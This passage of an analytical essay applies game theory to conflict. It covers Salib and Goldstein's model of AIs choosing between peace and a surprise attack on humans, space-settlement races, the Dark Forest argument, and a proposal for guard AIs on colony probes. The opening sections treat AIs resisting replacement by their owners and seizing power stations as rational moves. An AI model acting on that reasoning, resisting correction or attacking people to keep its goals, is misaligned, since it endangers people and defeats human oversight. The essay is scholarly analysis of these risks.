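In each cell of the payoff matrix, the AIs' payoff comes first, and V is what each side gets from peace. Salib and Goldstein set V at 3,000 under present law. A company owns its AI and has a strong reason to replace one that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI can expect this, and can expect the police and the army to help the company if the AI resists. Threats of punishment cannot deter the AI, because it already expects the worst.

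With V at 3,000, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides are greedy in the sense used here, and fear plays no part in the result. Salib and Goldstein chose this version because it is the hardest to solve, but they accept that other payoffs are possible. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, two sides that trusted each other would keep the peace, and each would attack only if it thought the chance of the other attacking was more than one third. These payoffs may better describe a modest AI, since it would have little use for the spoils.

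A law against deleting AIs would not reliably help. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but the AIs would accept this only if it left them with more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting back. Humans would want more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Salib and Goldstein show that if a surprise attack is worth 3,999, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide, so no arrangement satisfies both. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much, which is another commitment problem.

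They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. If each side gains 3 from each bargain, then after 1,667 bargains V is above 5,000, and peace is worth more than a surprise attack.

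Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains, and write that doing so would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the value of a bargain falls by less than 0.06% from one round to the next. Otherwise, even an endless series of bargains is worth less than 5,000. This limit equals a discount rate of about 20% a year with one bargain a day, but only 3% with one a week. Any risk that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The remedy therefore depends on trade being frequent or valuable.

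Fear also becomes important once V is above 5,000, because the game is now a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the other side attacks at the start, trade is the better choice when

p < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)

After 1,667 rounds V is 5,001, so even a 0.1% risk can ruin the peace. The two sides can tolerate a risk of 50% if they expect 2,000 rounds, and 83% if they expect 3,334. Contract rights can turn a hopeless game into one that depends on trust, but both sides must expect to gain much more from trade than from an attack.

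Salib and Goldstein recognise that this will last only if human work stays useful to AIs. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might hire people to look after its servers and save its chips for work it values more. But if it is short of electricity, which people also need, it would do better to seize the power stations. Carlsmith expects human workers to be uncompetitive at almost everything in the long run. Even if AIs kept hiring people, the wages might not cover the cost of staying alive.

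The rights could still do some good before then. *Risk-Averse AIs* lists them among the ways to make an AI more confident that people will pay it, and that confidence allowed payment to work despite a rival. The library AI might not need to store spare servers if a court would return a stolen one. It would still need them if the likely thief were an AI in another country, where the court had no power.

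Trade may also prevent attacks without ending the wish for protection, as it did among Abbink and colleagues' students, who went on buying weapons.

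## Does the argument hold against rivals no one has seen?

The westerners know that the easterners exist, where they live and roughly how many fields they have. A civilisation deciding whether to settle other stars knows none of this about its possible rivals. People have found no sign of anyone else in space, but others may be hiding, or may be so far away that light from their first settlements has not reached us yet. The civilisation also can't get reassurance from rivals it hasn't found, because it has nobody to ask for a promise and nothing like the bridge to watch.

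### How fast could anyone expand?

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked how quickly a very advanced civilisation could claim the universe. He assumed that it could turn any matter entirely into energy, and that its probes could build copies of themselves from whatever they found on arrival. If the civilisation makes a share f of its matter into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

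√(1 − f²)

If half of the matter goes into probes, they travel at 87% of the speed of light. To reach 99%, only 14% of the matter can go into probes, so there are less than a third as many. To be able to stop, even a probe with a perfect engine must be at least 3.7 times as heavy as its payload at 87%, and about 20 times as heavy at 99.5%.

At these speeds a grain of dust explodes on impact, and the thin gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube travelling at 99.7% of the speed of light would heat to the melting point of iron. So there is probably a top speed that extra resources can do little to raise.

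Suppose two groups from the same star start racing at the same moment, and each can see the other's plans. The richer group can use its extra energy to send a slightly faster probe to every place the poorer group has chosen. It arrives first everywhere, so a group with 49% of the matter may get nothing. This is like a contest function with infinite γ.

The poorer group can do better if it secretly gives up most places and sends a few very fast probes to the best ones. If the richer group found out, it could do the same and still win, though it would have to leave some other places until later. If both groups reach the top speed, the winner depends on luck, such as whose probe breaks down on the way. Sandberg thinks this could lead the groups to launch probes that will probably fail, which is another form of rent dissipation.

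Leaving first is not always an advantage, because a later and faster probe can overtake an earlier one. Over a distance L, it is worth waiting up to d years to raise the speed from v₁ to v₂ if

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

On a journey of a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to travel faster by one billionth of the speed of light. Both groups may therefore wait until their technology stops improving. If both do, the richer group wins everything, so the poorer one has a reason to leave early and in secret.

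### Why settle nearby first?

A group that is behind can also catch up by first expanding slowly close to home. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away, which they reach in 240 years at 83% of the speed of light. The other group's probes could reach only 55% of the speed of light and would need 361 years. If that group first settles nearby stars and uses their matter to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to spend between seven and 40 years gathering matter, because a shorter time yields too little and a longer one gives the first group too long a head start.

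The richer group loses in this example only because it ignores the nearby stars, which it could also have claimed first. Sandberg calls that a major strategic mistake. His example gives anyone who wants distant matter a reason to take nearby matter as soon as possible. It also makes modest expansion harder to interpret, because a civilisation that settles ten nearby stars may want only those ten or may be preparing to take many more.

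The case for racing against aliens depends mainly on how far away they are likely to be. Suppose there is one civilisation in every cube of space a billion light years across. Matter much closer than that is probably still free, but there is relatively little of it. There is far more matter further out, but a nearer civilisation has probably already taken it. Most of what a civilisation could win by racing is therefore roughly a billion light years away. If civilisations are eight times rarer, that distance doubles. If they are rare enough, the expansion of the universe keeps them apart for ever, so there is no one to pre-empt.

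Distances this large make the race much less urgent. A civilisation that waits a thousand years before launching probes at nearly the speed of light gives up a thousand light years out of a billion, or about three millionths of the volume it could have reached. Fear of unseen aliens is therefore a weak reason to hurry, unless they live much closer. Sandberg notes that fast-expanding civilisations cannot be very common, since one of them would probably have taken our part of space before we appeared. A rival from the same solar system is a stronger reason to hurry, because with a thousand-year start it could take everything.

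### What a long race does to the settlers

Even if the first settlers are moderate, those at the frontier may not stay that way. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who send out "seeds", each able to start a colony at a new star. In the model, nobody enforces claims to empty stars, so each star belongs to whoever lands first.

Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after growing for 100 years. Seeds take 10 years to cross each unit of distance, and nine in ten are lost in each unit. Colonists who settle one unit away start 100 new colonies and advance one unit every 110 years. Colonists who fly three units before stopping start only one new colony on average, but advance three units every 130 years, about two and a half times as fast. Those who try to fly four units die out.

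After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are therefore those who fly three units. Hanson's first result is that, at a stable frontier, only one of all the seeds launched from a star survives to settle another, so all the growth at each star goes into reaching the next one. If more than one survived, some colonists could use the surplus to leave earlier or fly further, and pull ahead of the rest.

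This race can happen without fear or greed. Settlers who prefer to stay and build fall behind, and those who remain in front spend everything on moving on, like Carlsmith's locusts. But the settlers who fall behind may still do quite well. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The racers have no time for resources that take long to exploit, so they could leave plenty behind for a patient civilisation.

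The result requires many generations of colonies that differ in their values and are free to act on them. Sandberg expects less waste, because probes could travel directly to distant galaxies in a few long jumps, leaving selection little time to work. He also calculates that travelling at maximum speed would take only a very small fraction of the matter the probes could reach. But he warns that colonies will be unable to coordinate once they are far apart, so starting with bad rules, or none, could lead to major waste. Hanson (2008) also wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

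### The Dark Forest

Everyone in these races wants empty stars, whereas the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, is about killing other civilisations. Liu compares civilisations to armed hunters moving silently through a forest. A hunter who meets another shoots because he can't tell whether the other is dangerous.

Liu also explains, in passages quoted in Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information*, why it is not safe to ignore a weak neighbour. Human technology developed over about three hundred years, which is an explosion on the scale of the universe. Suppose a civilisation sees a neighbour 100 light years away. Its information is already a century old, and its strike would take at least another century to arrive, so it has to guess how strong the neighbour will be after at least two hundred years of growth. This is the same fear of a rising rival that produced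 the commitment problem, but with no chance to bargain first.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, explain why talking might not help. People can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and seeing what they do as they speak. Two civilisations that only exchange signals can't do this, so they may never understand each other. Fear could then push both towards the risk-dominant choice, the one that does better if the other side is equally likely to make either choice. In the first valley table this was to occupy the valley, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that between civilisations it is to attack.

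They stopped short of advising anyone to strike first, and the argument has a gap. Risk dominance identifies the better choice when a stranger is equally likely to strike or hold back, but a civilisation that knows nothing about the stranger has no particular reason to assume those odds. If it is confident enough that the stranger will hold back, peace is still the better choice.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) reports a computer simulation in which selfish civilisations always created a warlike universe. Civilisations that disliked destroying others sometimes attacked too, if they couldn't tell whether a growing neighbour would threaten them later. But the simulation gives attackers three advantages that real attackers would lack: every civilisation's location is known, attacks arrive instantly, and they always destroy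 a weaker target.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, thinks this uncertainty could deter even very aggressive civilisations. An attacker must identify its target correctly, hit it, destroy it completely, and be sure that no other civilisation will respond. If it is 95% sure of each, it is only 81% sure of all four. The remaining 19% is a large risk for a civilisation that might otherwise survive for billions of years.

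Jebari and Asker (2024) make a more hopeful argument in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They reason that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others we had not found. Since none has attacked us, something may be preventing attacks. If we and the civilisation we found both reasoned this way, each would expect the other to hold back, and we would escape the trap. However, the others may not have noticed us yet. Our survival is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because only civilisations that have survived can wonder why nobody has attacked them.

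### What if someone else is watching?

Many models of when to strike first leave out anyone the attacker has not seen. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the question and finds that ten do this: all seven about conflict in general and three of the nine about civilisations in space. Dam asks how likely an unseen civilisation must be to act before these models' advice becomes unreliable.

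In the main example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that will attack it in every period after the first. Each attack has a 99% chance of destroying it. Striking the neighbour first has a 90% chance of success. Ordinary dangers also give the civilisation a 10% chance of dying in each period. It wants only to survive for as many periods as possible.

Over the first period and two later ones, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If nobody else is around, it should strike, because doing so gains it 0.72 of a period.

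But a third civilisation may be watching. In the worst case for striking, it would attack a civilisation that strikes, but would protect one that holds back and destroy the hostile neighbour for it. Striking would then give about 1.9 periods and doing nothing about 2.8, a difference of 0.9. Let w be the chance that an unseen civilisation acts at all. Striking is sure to be the better bet, whatever that civilisation might do, only if

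(1 − w) × 0.72 > w × 0.9

This is true if w is below about 0.445. The table shows how the threshold changes over longer periods. The last column assumes that unseen civilisations may attack but never help.

| Later periods | Gain from striking if nobody else acts | Largest possible loss from striking if someone does | Threshold for w | Threshold without helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
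| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The gain from striking levels off because ordinary dangers will probably destroy the civilisation within about ten periods anyway. A powerful protector could keep the civilisation alive for all 200 periods, so the civilisation could lose far more by driving that protector away. The very low threshold in the last row therefore depends on an almost perfect protector. The last column is a better guide for anyone who finds that far-fetched, and the threshold hardly changes there.

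Distance also raises the threshold. Over six periods, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the nearest unseen civilisation is too far away for its response to arrive before the fifth later period. But the civilisation making the choice can't be certain that nobody is closer.

Dam does not conclude that striking is wrong above the threshold. The advice to hold back also has a threshold below one half, and unseen rivals can even make striking safer. In one example, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A stronger enemy then expects to find less left to destroy and goes elsewhere. On average, the striker is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. Above the threshold, then, a case for striking needs some view of what unseen civilisations would do, as well as facts about the known neighbour, unless the civilisation knows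 that every other choice would destroy it.

### From striking to taking

Dam's result is about striking a neighbour that a civilisation has found, not about taking empty stars, so we cannot use its thresholds for pre-emptive expansion. But the same kind of omission can spoil an argument for taking. In the first valley table, westerners who are sure the easterners will move in do 4 better by moving in too. Suppose a hidden people in the hills might object to the westerners' fort and make them lose a further 12. The westerners should then build the fort only if they think the chance of that loss is below one third.

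Extra resources may help against any enemy, including one that nobody has found, whereas a strike removes only one enemy. If the hill people were going to attack no matter what the westerners did, extra fields and guards would be worth more. A civilisation that fears strangers in general therefore has a better reason to gather resources than to destroy the one stranger it has found.

However, a civilisation spread over a thousand stars is easier to notice than one that stays at home, and in a dark forest the safest policy is to stay hidden. Fear of unseen rivals is therefore a reason both to grow and to stay small. Which reason is stronger depends on whether rivals are more likely to outgrow the civilisation or to find it, and nobody has evidence about either.

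Lane expects advanced civilisations to choose concealment. He argues that they would want information, but not materials, from other stars, since recycling at home would take less effort than transport. That is a good reason not to ship iron between stars, but settlers could use matter where they found it to build more probes, as in the races above. A frightened civilisation might also claim matter it had no use for to keep it from a rival.

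### Is space defence-dominant?

If a civilisation could easily defend its own star, it would have much less to fear from a neighbour with a thousand stars. Sandberg assumes that no one can gain by seizing matter that someone else has claimed. The owner could destroy it rather than hand it over, and the invader would have spent resources for nothing. This should deter invaders that want resources, but not one that attacks out of fear, because it would be satisfied if the owner's resources were gone.

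Defenders do have an advantage in supplies. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that defenders can use everything they have at home, while attackers must carry their forces a very long way. But a large civilisation can gather forces from a growing region and aim them all at one place, and it is not clear which effect is larger. Sandberg and his colleagues expect two old civilisations that have expanded at the same speed to have nearly equal resources at the border where they meet. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe would separate distant civilisations and protect them from each other.

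Very fast weapons could favour the attacker. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives the example of a ship flying so close to the speed of light that a year-long journey takes less than an hour on board. Its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. A defender would therefore have to know its path in advance, though this would be easier because the ship could hardly turn.

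Such a ship would travel far faster than the speed at which Sandberg's one-metre cube begins to melt. A slower ship would give more warning: at 99% of the speed of light, one launched from ten light years away would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch. That may be enough time for automatic defences, but they would have to be ready before anyone knew there was an enemy. Destroying a settled planet may therefore be much easier than capturing it, and a civilisation could be fairly safe from conquest but still at risk of being destroyed by a frightened neighbour.

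If defence won against both, the case for taking matter as insurance would mostly disappear. L, which stood for the harm a rival does with the land it takes in the earlier formula for when to claim land, would be close to zero. A civilisation content with one star could stay there and let others have the rest. Those who wanted more would still race, perhaps harder, because whoever landed first could keep a star for good.

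### A guard on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to restrain that race. The title refers to philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. On Earth, police and courts can punish someone after a crime. If the inhabitants of one galaxy attacked another, those in neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and by then would have little reason to start a war that would consume many resources.

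Every probe that left the solar system would therefore carry a highly capable AI to enforce a short list of rules. It would stop colonists from seizing what belonged to others, creating suffering on a vast scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also limit wasteful racing and prevent any probe from leaving the colony without a copy of itself. To enforce these rules, the AI would have to remain more powerful than everyone else in the colony. Within these rules, the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

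In Hobbes's terms, each colony would have a sovereign from its first day. The guards could also solve some commitment problems. Two distant colonies could ask the guard in each to enforce a bargain, so neither would have to wait millions of years to learn that the other had cheated.

A mistake in the rules could last a very long time. Rules that were too strict or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but the wrong people might rewrite them if they were too easy to change. Identical guards could all have the same fault. Varying their designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought thinks a single rogue star system might be able to destroy everyone within its reach. The guards would probably also have to watch every large factory in a colony. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards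 would enforce only the short list.

These guards would bind only settlers from our own solar system, so they would put those settlers at a disadvantage if aliens exist and are free to race. Pausing for a thousand years to get the rules right would lose very little, as the earlier calculation showed. A permanent speed limit would lose far more, because settlers travelling at 90% of the speed of light instead of 99% would reach about a quarter less space in any given time. Delaying the start would therefore be wiser than slowing the settlers down permanently.

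The rule would also have to be in force before the first probe left. If one escaped without a guard, later probes might still overtake it. A guard travelling at 90% of the speed of light could leave up to 177 years after a rogue probe moving at 50% and still be first to reach a point 200 light years away. But if the rogue probe was flying at the top speed, no later probe could catch it.
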